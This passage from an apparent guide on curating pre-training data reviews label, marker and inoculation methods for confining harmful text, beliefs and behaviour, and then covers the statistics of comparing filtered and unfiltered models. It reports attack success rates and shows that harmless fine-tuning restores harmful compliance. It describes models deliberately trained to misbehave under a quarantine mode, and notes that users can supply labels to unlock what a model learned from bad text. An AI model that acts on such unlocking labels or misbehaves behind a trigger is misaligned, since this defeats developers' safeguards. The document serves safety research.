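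In the mixture formula, a label is evidence about the source, and a perfect label sets w to zero or one before the text begins. Real labels usually come from a classifier that makes mistakes. If the classifier catches nine in ten abusive documents, like the filter in the earlier example, the documents it labels good are the same mixture the filter would have left. An ideal predictor given the label "good" therefore behaves like one trained on the filtered corpus, and two loaded passages in a row would still raise w to 72%.

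So in theory, labelling bad text is no safer than deleting it. Labelling lets the model learn from the bad documents, which may improve its factual knowledge and its ability to recognise abuse. But anyone who runs the model can also access what it learned from them, by leaving out the good label or supplying the bad one. This is a strong reason to delete instructions that could help someone build a weapon.

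### Conditional training

The basic method is known as conditional training. The developer scores every document with a classifier, picks a threshold, and puts one of two special tokens in front of each document. Training then proceeds as usual, with the loss at each position equal to

loss = −log P(actual next token | label, text so far)

The label is part of the context, so the model can lower its loss by predicting differently after each label. When the model is in use, the developer puts the good label before each prompt and blocks the model from generating either label.

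Google used toxicity tokens in a similar way for PaLM 2. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tomasz Korbak and others tested conditional training in 2023 on models with around 100 million parameters, using labels based on human preference scores. The models pre-trained with labels produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned to behave better.

The label and the prompt can conflict, however. If the classifier is good, the model almost never trains on an abusive passage that follows the good label, so a user who writes such a passage after the developer's good label creates a combination the model has hardly seen. The formula is little help in predicting what the model will do then, and with a perfect classifier it would require dividing zero by zero. Whether a real network follows the label or the passage depends on how it generalises, which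 can only be determined by testing.

### Rewriting, refusals and a warning marker

Maini and colleagues combined labels with several other treatments in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They first scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) with two classifiers and kept the higher score, because they preferred flagging harmless text to missing harmful text. But they avoided using Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer because it exaggerated risks too often. For example, it scored a light-hearted article about motorised sunglasses 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure.

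They then treated the harmful pages in much the same way as the later timing experiments in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3. For example, the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The researchers turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then turned these dialogues into "moral education" articles about the ethics of such requests. They also inserted the warning marker into harmful text at random positions that made up 5% of its length.

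Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful prompts that a model complied with. They tested the base models, then tested them again after instruction training that included refusals, and a third time after fine-tuning on school mathematics. The last column of the table is for the marker-based generation method from the timing experiments.

| Stage | Ordinary pre-training | Safety pre-training | Safety pre-training, marker used during generation |
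|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1 | 28.8 | 11.6 |
| After instruction training | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8 | 23.0 | 8.3 |

After instruction training, the three versions looked almost equally safe, but a little harmless fine-tuning brought back most of the difference between them. Safety pre-training made refusals more durable, but it didn't make them secure. After the fine-tuning, one safety-pretrained model went from complying with 0.7% of harmful requests to complying with 23.0%, a large increase, although the researchers describe the rise in these models as marginal. Even the best version went from zero to about one request in twelve.

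### Safe text alone and safe text with rewritten pages

Maini and colleagues trained further models, adding one treatment at a time, to find out which treatments mattered. They report attack success for these models only after the mathematics fine-tuning. *Safety Pretraining* also gives average scores across nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not for the version with refusals and no moral education.

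| Training text | Attack success after fine-tuning (%) | Benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Safe pages only (score 0) | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1 | not reported |
| The same, plus refusals and moral education | 23.0 | 42.9 |

Training only on safe pages made the model 5 points easier to attack than training on everything. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. The difference is small enough that chance may have contributed, but the safe-only model in the later timing study was also the least safe before instruction training.

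Rewriting the mildly harmful pages lowered the rate by about 10 points compared with safe pages alone, and the refusals lowered it by another 8.5. The contribution of moral education is uncertain because the paper's chart gives a final rate of 23.0%, an improvement of about 2 points, while its text gives 20.0%. By either figure, the rewritten pages and the refusals each helped more than moral education, although the text describes its gain as the largest.

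Part of the refusals' benefit may come from their format. They show an assistant declining a harmful request, which is also what earns a good score on the tests. The stories about well-behaved AIs had a similar advantage when Tice and colleagues used test questions that matched the stories.

The safe-only model's average score on the general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points, so it does not appear to have lost much knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 34.6%, compared with 35.2% for original text and 33.0% once rewritten pages were included. Maini and colleagues warn that training on safe text alone risks a significant loss of factual coverage, and these tests may contain few questions about the subjects that the filter removed.

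The table also has no model trained on both the harmful pages and their rewritten versions without a marker, because the rewritten pages replaced the originals. A developer with both versions of a corpus would most want to know about this case.

### A marker that works as a detector

The marked model probably trained on both versions, because the marker goes into the harmful originals. In conditional training, the developer supplies a label in the prompt. With the marked model, the generation method instead uses the probability of the marker to avoid text that raises it.

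The mixture formula shows what this probability measures. In harmful text, about 5% of tokens are markers, and in safe text none are. An ideal predictor that gives the text so far a probability w of being harmful therefore expects a marker next with probability

P(marker) ≈ 0.05 × w

If one possible continuation has a w of 60% and another 0.2%, the marker's probabilities are about 3% and 0.01%. Discarding the half of the continuations with the highest marker probabilities removes the first one. The model acts as its own toxicity classifier, which takes some extra computation for each token.

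Long prompts complicate this. Only 0.6% of harmful 100-token passages would contain no marker, so an ideal predictor treats 100 unmarked tokens as strong evidence that a text is safe. The absence of markers therefore acts as a weak label for good text, which makes a harmful continuation less likely. It also lowers the marker's probability in any harmful continuation that does occur. This may not matter much, because the method only needs to rank the possible continuations correctly.

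Most of the marker's benefit seems to come from its use during generation. Without that use, the safety-pretrained model had an attack success rate of 23.0% after the mathematics fine-tuning. The model trained on all the rewritten data had the same rate in the step-by-step comparison, which doesn't mention the marker. So there is no clear sign that the marker improves a model's ordinary output.

Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the marker only in instruction training, after ordinary pre-training. After the mathematics fine-tuning, attacks on this model succeeded about 30% of the time, compared with about 8% when the marker had been in the pre-training data. They conclude that a model needs the marker from pre-training onwards. But the 8% matches the result of the full method, so the model with the lower rate was presumably also trained on the rewritten pages and refusals, which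 would explain some of the gap.

The downside for ordinary users is also unclear. The researchers tested the models on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and report no loss of helpfulness, but in their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal".

### Labels that affect what a model believes

Conditional training and the warning marker both affect how a model writes when it is in use. A label could also act during training, by changing how much the model learns from the text that follows. If so, a developer might be able to train on unreliable text without its claims carrying over into the model's output, and wouldn't need to supply a label when the model is used.

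Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) found some evidence for this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, though they mostly studied fine-tuning rather than pre-training. They gave about 4,000 famous people random strings as aliases, then fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on text about them. The text included definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a tag that stands for a source. It also included questions about the aliases, such as what xyz did, with the answer "Queen".

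One tag always marked definitions that agreed with the questions and answers, and another always marked definitions that contradicted them. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn which tag marked reliable definitions only by comparing definitions with answers in other documents.

In a second stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. All the definitions were accurate, but some carried the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions.

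Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. It predicted both groups of definitions about equally well, as measured by loss, but used one group more when answering. A low loss on an unreliable document therefore doesn't show that the model will use its content in answers.

The researchers tested whether the model retrieves the tag when it answers. They trained a linear probe on its activations during questions about an alias, and the probe couldn't identify which tag had introduced that alias. The tag therefore seems to have had its effect mainly during learning. They also compared how training on a definition and training on its questions would change the model's parameters. The two changes pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag, so learning such a definition should improve the related answers more. The researchers can't yet fully explain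 why this happens.

Several conditions affected the result:

- The tag had to predict reliability. When each tag came with accurate definitions half the time, the model didn't distinguish between them.
- The name had to come last in the definition. With the name before the alias, the effect disappeared, which fits other evidence that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".
- The model had to be large enough. The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters, perhaps because smaller models knew too little about the people to notice contradictions.

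A mostly accurate label can also do damage. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model's answers followed false definitions with the trusted tag more than true definitions with the distrusted one, even though the questions in its training data supported the true ones. A myth in a source labelled as trusted could therefore do more harm than the same myth without a label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that a model might treat widespread conspiracy theories as reliable because many documents support them.

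The researchers also trained a very small model from scratch on an artificial version of the task, with numbers instead of people. The effect was weak but statistically significant, so it doesn't require ordinary pre-training. This doesn't show that the effect is large enough to matter in a real web corpus, and the researchers list the toy data as a limitation.

### Source names and junk facts

A label can also help a model store useful facts rather than junk. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures how much knowledge a model can store per parameter. In one experiment, models trained on each useful document 100 times, in a mix that was about one-eighth useful text and seven-eighths junk.

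When the junk resembled random facts, the models stored much less useful knowledge unless training continued for far longer. This is compatible with Ru and colleagues' finding that random tokens did almost no damage, because a model can recognise a string of random tokens almost at once. A made-up fact looks just like a useful one, so the model uses capacity on both.

Adding one special token to the start of each useful document reduced the loss of stored knowledge. With this token, models trained on each useful document 300 times alongside junk stored about as much per parameter as models trained on the documents 100 times without junk. The paper compares the token to a web address such as "wikipedia.org" and recommends adding addresses to all pre-training documents. Nobody would have to judge the sources, because the models learn which addresses lead to useful knowledge.

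This advice is easy to follow because crawlers already record the address of every page, but it offers limited protection against falsehood. In this experiment, a fact was useful if it recurred often, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues defined usefulness as agreement with other text. A website that repeats the same myth on thousands of pages would count as useful by the first definition. The label helps a model remember what a source contains, true or not.

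### Why a warning may not confine a claim

A plain warning may not work as well as a trusted source name. Suppose a fine-tuning set consists of articles that repeat a false claim, each beginning with the sentence "The following is false." The model can lower its loss by making the claim more probable only after the warning, or by making it more probable everywhere. Both reduce the loss equally because every article carries the warning, so nothing in the data favours the first.

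A real network may well learn something closer to the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that even definitions with the unreliable tag made the model's answers slightly worse than giving it no definition. The model had partly learned a connection that its training data contradicted, probably because the alias and the name appeared side by side.

They also replaced the two random tags with "is" and "is not" and fine-tuned a model only on the resulting definitions. When they asked directly who an alias stood for, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. When they asked about attributes such as the country where the person lived, the "is" statements had no advantage. The model may have overlooked the "not", or it may have drawn few conclusions from either group of statements.

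Adding unlabelled text that contradicts the claim to the fine-tuning set could keep the model from making the claim more probable everywhere, because doing so would raise the loss on that text. An ordinary pre-training corpus often contains such text, at least for well-known subjects, but a small fine-tuning set may contain none unless the developer adds it.

### Tags that switch a belief on

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to build a tag that confines beliefs in this way. They wanted a model that would believe any false statement placed inside a "facts" tag in its prompt and would otherwise stay the same. Researchers could then test how an AI with a certain belief behaves, without training a new model for each belief.

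The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on articles, textbook passages and other documents, each written as if a false claim were true. A tag before each document stated the claim. They computed the loss only on the document, so the model learned to use the tag but not to write it.

They also added documents with a true fact in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign that the following text was false. Other added examples were ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact in the tag, paired with the original model's own answers. These trained the model to behave normally when the tag gave it no reason to change.

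Sutradhar and Roger counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the false fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts that were not in the training data, the original model did this 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user insisted that the belief was wrong, the model gave it up more often than a belief trained in without a tag.

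Confinement can easily fail if the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, is too high. They tried three rates, with the higher two at two and four times the lowest. With the tag present, all three produced the same level of belief within 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at its original level at the lowest rate, but at the higher two the model began to believe false facts. A developer who tested only with the tag would have seen no difference between the three rates.

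The tag also seems to limit the side effects of training on falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger asked their models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. The model trained with the tag kept most of the original model's ability to tell them apart, while models trained on a single false fact without a tag lost much of that ability. This is some of the better evidence that a label can keep false text from damaging what a model knows, although the models were fine-tuned on synthetic documents.

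### A token that confines bad behaviour

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to confine a model's behaviour rather than its beliefs. Post-training data sometimes teaches a useful skill along with a bad habit, and a developer may be unable to separate the two. They wanted the model to show the skill everywhere but the habit only after a token named after quarantine. The token was new to the model's vocabulary, so it started with no meaning.

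In midtraining, they trained a base model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that may misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it. The documents included examples and attributed the misbehaviour to the mode. They also trained the model again on 300 million tokens of its original pre-training data to limit forgetting.

After ordinary chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gives dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. In some versions, the answers were also in German, in capital letters, or in the style of Shakespeare or a poem. Throughout this fine-tuning, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before a conversation) told the model that it was in quarantine mode. The researchers then tested the model without this prompt.

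The model gave risky advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a control model that was fine-tuned with the same quarantine prompts but never trained on the documents about quarantine. On six tests of broader misbehaviour, the average rates were 17% for the model and 41% for the control. The harmless writing styles still carried over to the tests, as intended.

The control model misbehaved about as much as a model fine-tuned on the same advice without any system prompt. So an unfamiliar label in front of bad text gave no protection by itself, and the protection came from the documents that explained the label. Documents about AIs deceiving their developers or helping malicious users also reduced the risky advice, although they didn't focus on such advice.

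However, prompts that resembled those used in fine-tuning brought back some of the misbehaviour, even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably on models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity to training settings, which would fit the effect of the learning rate in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment.

A simpler method, inoculation prompting, did at least as well. The developer fine-tunes the model on the bad answers with an ordinary instruction to give dangerous advice, then removes the instruction. This led to less risky advice than the quarantine token did, similar rates of broader misbehaviour, and better transfer of the writing styles. The instruction needs no midtraining because the model can already follow it. It also accounts for the bad answers without a change in how an assistant normally behaves.

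One possible reason this instruction works when a plain warning can fail is that the instruction describes the text that follows it. A model would already predict dangerous advice after a request for it, so fine-tuning on that advice changes the model less. A confident article supporting a claim is harder to predict after a statement that the claim is false, so the model has to change more to predict it. O'Brien and colleagues give a similar reason for inoculation prompting, that the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, but none of these experiments tests the comparison with factual warnings.

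### Where to put a label and whether to train on it

A language model predicts text from left to right, so a label can affect only the predictions that come after it. If a disclaimer comes at the end of an article, the model learns to predict the article's claims without it. The randomly placed warning marker has the same problem to a lesser degree. With markers at 5% of positions, a harmful passage runs for about 20 tokens on average before the first one. This delay matters little when the marker is used to detect harmful text, but it would make the marker a poor way to tell a model in advance that a passage is harmful.

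Whether to include the label in the loss also depends on its purpose. Sutradhar and Roger excluded their tag because they wanted the model to respond to it but never write it. Maini and colleagues had to include their marker because their method depends on the probability the model assigns to it. O'Brien and colleagues trained on their token but point out that a developer can block the model from generating it, so that the model can't enter quarantine mode on its own.

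Someone who downloads the model can undo this or type the label themselves. That matters less for toxic language, which is easy to produce anyway, than for rare technical knowledge. It also matters less if the label affected what the model stored, as in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, because removing the label when using the model can't restore a fact the model never learned.

The experiments that come closest to confining false beliefs or bad behaviour all used fine-tuning, one of them after midtraining. The pre-training experiments measured attack success or stored knowledge, and the largest model Maini and colleagues trained with a marker had 1.7 billion parameters. A developer planning to label a full web corpus would therefore need to test the model without a label, with the wrong label, and with prompts that resemble the bad text.

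## How to interpret raw-data and cleaned-data models that score the same

Suppose a developer trains a matched pair, and the raw-data and cleaned-data models each answer 60% of 1,000 benchmark questions correctly. The equal score has at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once, so it doesn't by itself show that the bad text had no effect on the raw-data model.

| Explanation | What to measure | Result that would support it |
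|---|---|---|
| The removed text had no bearing on the questions | Search the removed documents for the subjects of the questions | Few relevant documents |
| The models differ in something the benchmark doesn't cover | Test both models with prompts that resemble the removed text | A gap on those prompts |
| Having less text cancelled out the benefit of cleaner text | Train a third model on the raw corpus after deleting the same amount of text at random | The third model scores below both |
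| Post-training hid a difference | Test the base models, or fine-tune the finished assistants further | A gap before post-training or after the fine-tuning |
| The filter missed much of its target | Have people read a random sample of the documents it kept | Many unwanted documents in the sample |
| The difference is smaller than the noise | Add questions and repeat the training runs | A gap that emerges as the interval narrows |

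A filter can easily remove text that doesn't affect a benchmark but matters for other tasks. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but did clearly worse on the biology that had been filtered out. Later treatment can even reverse a ranking, as steering did for the toxicity of models trained with and without 4chan posts.

A filter that misses much of its target also limits what the comparison can show. Suppose 2% of the raw documents are abusive, and readers find 5 abusive documents in a random sample of 500 from the cleaned corpus. The filter caught only about half of the abuse, so the experiment compared a corpus with 2% abuse to one with about 1%. The result is weak evidence about the effect of removing all the abuse.

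### Noise from the choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could ask, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a model answers a fraction p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n questions is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

or about 1.5 percentage points when p is 60% and n is 1,000. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about ±4.3 points. Equal scores are therefore compatible with cleaning having raised or lowered accuracy by 4 points.

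Usually the errors aren't independent, because both models find many of the same questions hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing two models question by question for this reason. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't contribute to the difference. When the scores are equal, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(d / n)

where d is the share of questions that exactly one of the models answers correctly. If d is 12%, the 95% interval shrinks to about ±2.1 points.

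That value of d is typical when one model is a compressed copy of the other, with its parameters stored less precisely to save memory. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) found a median of 12% across 1,707 comparisons. Separately pre-trained models are less alike. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. The seed sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Models that differed only in their seed agreed moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models that each score 60% had the same kappa for which questions they got right, d would be 24% and the interval about ±3.0 points. Pairing would still help, but much less than for compressed models.

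Two models can also get the same score by answering different questions correctly. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. A developer should check which questions only one model answered correctly. If the cleaned-data model does worse mainly on medicine and better on history, the filter may have removed useful medical text. Training two models on the same corpus with different seeds shows how much disagreement to expect from chance.

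Rewordings of one question aren't independent, so counting each as a new question makes the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids this by resampling each question together with all its rewordings. Random sampling of answers can also distort the interval, because a model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the prediction noise.

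### When neither model produces anything harmful

Harmful outputs are often so rare that the usual formula for standard error doesn't work. If a model produces none in 1,000 prompts, it gives a standard error of zero, as if we were certain that the true rate is zero.

A better approach is to find the rates that would make such a clean result unlikely. If the true rate is r, the chance of no harmful output in n independent prompts is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so a clean result on 1,000 prompts still allows a rate of up to 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful outputs in a million conversations. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial, since the drug may still cause them.

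The rule also assumes that the test uses prompts representative of those that matter. In the earlier example of a corpus with 1% bad documents, the raw-data model continued a neutral opening with a slur about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a model that never saw the bad source. Detecting that gap with 80% probability would take roughly 8,000 prompts per model. After the loaded opening, the rates were 6.8% and 0.1%, so a little over 100 prompts per model would be enough. Choosing more relevant prompts can therefore help far more than adding less relevant ones.

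### Testing for equivalence

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) warns that researchers often conclude an effect is absent because a significance test didn't detect it. If a benchmark had few enough questions, a significance test would fail to detect a difference between almost any two models. No statistical test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter.

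The researcher first chooses a margin m, the largest difference in scores that would not matter in practice. The researcher then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference below −m and the other to rule out a difference above +m. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, both pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and +m.

For the two models at 60%, with d at 24%, the 90% interval is about ±2.5 points. The developer can claim the models are equivalent to within 3 points on this type of question, but not to within 2. The experiment was too small to determine whether they differ by more than 2 points.

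Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it is

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

With d at 24%, the developer needs about 3,700 questions for a margin of 2 points and about 14,800 for a margin of 1 point. If the true difference is small but not zero, the developer needs more.

Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they could pick one just wide enough for the test to pass. The margin should also reflect what people care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain measured on a 100-millimetre scale, where 9 millimetres is a common margin because patients start to feel "slightly better" with a change of that size. A developer might accept a 2-point loss on a trivia test in return for a safer model, but a 2-point rise in compliance with requests for weapons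 instructions would be serious.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on logic puzzles in English and Korean, reports significant differences between the two languages for four models. None of the differences exceeded 4.8 points, and the researchers had set a margin of 10, so they treated the two versions as equally difficult. A 10-point margin would be much too wide for comparing two training corpora.

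Few claims of equivalence meet this standard. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none came with a numerical margin set in advance. Readers could apply the same test to a claim that a filter does not harm general ability.

### Noise from training

Adding benchmark questions doesn't reduce the random variation between training runs. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 corpora at 14 sizes, with three seeds each. At a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds reached 2 percentage points for some corpora on most benchmarks. With that much variation, the difference between one raw-data run and one cleaned-data run has a 95% interval of about ±5.5 points. Five runs on each corpus would narrow it to about ±2.5 points, or somewhat more because the developer has to estimate the variation from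 so few runs.

Other experiments suggest that the noise depends heavily on the test:

- A later part of *Physics of Language Models* found large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Some tests, such as HellaSwag, were relatively stable.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with three seeds. A treatment raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points each time, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points.
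- Van der Wal and colleagues found that most average scores were consistent across seeds, but two of the ten largest models were outliers, and their training loss had spiked.

Bias tests may be especially noisy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores on several measures of gender bias, including CrowS-Pairs, varied widely between seeds. They attributed this to unreliable tests, such as ones with few or badly written questions, rather than to real differences in bias. A developer comparing two corpora on such a test could easily mistake chance variation between seeds for the effect of a successful filter, or miss a real improvement.

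Using the same document order for both models removes little of this noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting parameters and the data order of a 300-million-parameter model. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Even a small disturbance seems to produce most of the variation, so two runs that start identically may reach different losses by chance once their texts differ.

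If the developer draws a random sample from a larger corpus, the choice of sample also adds noise. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), redrawing the sample changed scores by about as much as changing the training seed, with a standard deviation of up to 0.56 points.

Developers who can't repeat a training run can roughly estimate the noise from a single run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints (saved copies) of a billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on a school science test varied by 1.7 points. Benchmarks that fluctuated more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs with different random seeds. Averaging results over several checkpoints reduced the noise, and so did measuring the probability of the correct text instead of counting correct answers.

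Checkpoint averages can still miss important differences. Wen and colleagues chose two checkpoints from a single OLMo 3 run whose benchmark scores were stable. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens had done well on their tests of generalisation, and the one at 4.9 trillion had done badly. After identical mathematics training, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on a hard science test and the later one 29.8%. After identical general post-training, they scored 53% and 21% respectively for resisting an attack that supplies the start of a harmful answer. Both checkpoints had trained on random samples of the same data, so a gap this large between a raw-data and a cleaned-data model might have nothing to do with cleaning.

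A small difference can still be convincing with enough runs. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two methods of cleaning web pages by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on each corpus. The benchmark averages were 15.4 and 14.2 points, with standard deviations of about 0.4. The worst run on the better corpus scored 14.8, higher than the best run on the other, which scored 14.5.

### Similar scores from different web pages

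The choice of text extractor barely affects standard scores but matters a lot for answering questions about tables. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) is the comparison mentioned earlier, in which most of the surviving pages came through with only one of three extractors. The researchers trained models on each extractor's text and tested them on a broad set of language benchmarks. They then trained further models on a mixture with 20% of its text from pages that contain data tables, and asked them questions about tables.

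| Extractor | Language benchmarks, 1 billion parameters | Language benchmarks, 7 billion parameters | Table questions, 7 billion parameters, table pages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 28.5 | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| trafilatura | 29.6 | 41.9 | 3.7 |
| jusText | 29.3 | 41.2 | 1.6 |

The small differences on the language benchmarks are probably noise. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller model three times each with resiliparse and trafilatura, resiliparse averaged 28.3 (standard deviation 0.7) and trafilatura averaged 28.6 (standard deviation 1.0). Trafilatura's apparent advantage shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3.

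The obvious cause of the gap on tables is that jusText usually deletes them and trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of their cells. The researchers couldn't measure the variation between runs at 7 billion parameters, but resiliparse led in every table format they tried, by up to 15 points according to The Decoder.

However, the table scores come from different models than the language scores, so they don't show that the original models differed on tables. A model trained for twice as long without the added table pages scored only 1.1, so the original models might all have scored close to zero, and we can't detect a difference between corpora with a test that every model fails. The gap appeared once the researchers added enough relevant pages for the extractor to affect the scores.

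Two finished models can have similar general scores and still differ widely on a specific task. DCLM-7B-8k and Llama-3-8B scored 56.0 and 56.5 on the language benchmarks, but 5.0 and 29.3 on the table questions. They come from different developers, so many things besides the extractor could explain that gap. When Li and colleagues replaced the last stage of DCLM's training with a mixture that included 20% table pages, its table score rose to 22.7, but its language score fell to 53.7. Averaging the new model's parameters with the original's, with 85% of the weight on the new model, restored most of the lost language score and left the table score at 22.4.

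### What to hold equal

Cleaning usually makes a corpus smaller, so two models can't match in every respect. Each way of matching them answers a different question.

| Held equal | Question answered |
|---|---|
| Total training tokens, with the smaller corpus repeated | Which corpus gives the better model for the same amount of training? |
| Number of different documents, with fresh clean text added or raw text deleted at random | Is a document that passes the filter worth more than an average one? |
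| Number of passes over each corpus | Can the developer save computation by skipping the removed text? |

Training models of the same size on the same number of tokens takes roughly the same computation. Running the filter takes additional computation, which can be substantial if a large model scores or rewrites every page.

Li and colleagues found that whether two corpora score the same can depend on how many raw pages are available. They trained billion-parameter models for the same number of tokens, either on text from resiliparse alone or on a larger corpus that combined the three extractors. With the full pool of raw pages, training made 3.6 passes over the resiliparse corpus and 2.1 over the combined one, and the models scored 33.9 and 33.8. With a quarter of the pool, the passes rose to 15.0 and 8.7, and the scores were 30.8 and 33.5. A developer with plenty of raw pages could therefore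 treat the corpora as equivalent, but would have a clear reason to prefer the larger one if pages were scarce.

### A more conclusive experiment

A better experiment would compare several amounts of unwanted text instead of only two corpora. A developer could return none, 10%, 50% or all of the removed documents to the cleaned corpus and replace the rest with clean text to keep the total equal. If toxicity rises steadily with the amount returned, chance is a much less likely explanation than it would be for a single difference between two models. For text that a model can learn from a few hundred examples, such as a planted phrase, the amounts should be set as document counts instead of percentages, because even 10% may be enough for the full effect.

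Each dose needs several training runs with different seeds, and the interval should reflect the variation between runs as well as between questions. With five runs on each of two corpora and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the 90% interval for the difference is about ±2.4 points. That is too wide to show that the two corpora's scores are within 2 points of each other, however many questions the developer used.

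The experiment should also include a check that its tests can detect a real effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero, and uses positive controls, where a real difference is known. For a pre-training experiment, the first check could compare two models trained on the raw corpus with different seeds. The second could compare models trained with and without a set of invented facts. If the tests miss the invented facts, equal scores on the removed subject are weak evidence that removing it had no effect.

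The developer should test every base model, give them all the same post-training, and test them again. The tests should cover general ability, the subject the filter targeted, and prompts that resemble the removed text. Loss on unwanted documents that none of the models trained on is often more sensitive than answers to questions, as Maiwald and colleagues found with viral proteins.

With so many tests, some will show a difference by chance. If cleaning had no effect at all, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result 64% of the time. When *evalci* (2026) corrected for multiple comparisons on a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. The developer should therefore name the main tests in advance and treat the others as suggestions for further work.

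The last stage is to fine-tune the models on harmless text and on small amounts of the removed material, and to record how quickly the unwanted behaviour or knowledge returns. This stage also needs repeating. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints from one run on insecure code, some became more likely to choose misaligned actions and others slightly less likely. Repeatedly fine-tuning a single checkpoint would miss that variation. Fine-tuning also adds noise, and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

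Testing four doses with three seeds each takes 12 pre-training runs, which few developers could do with a large model. Small models can help narrow the options. Magnusson and colleagues found that two corpora ranked the same way at 150 million parameters as at a billion in about 80% of pairs. The match is probably less reliable for pairs that perform similarly, as a corpus and its lightly filtered version are likely to do. Gu and colleagues showed that small models can also fail to learn rare material that a larger model would learn. A sensible compromise is to run all four doses on small models, then repeat the lowest and highest at the largest size the developer can afford.

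### What one model trained on both corpora can show

A model trained on both the raw and the cleaned corpus can show that good performance is possible despite the bad text. A developer can measure how often the model produces slurs, whether it prefers an error or its correction, and how much a label changes its answers. These measurements may be enough to decide whether to release the model.

A raw-data model's scores alone don't show how the raw text changed the model. If it scores 60%, it might have scored 55% or 65% without that text. An earlier checkpoint of the same model isn't a suitable comparison because it had less training of every kind.

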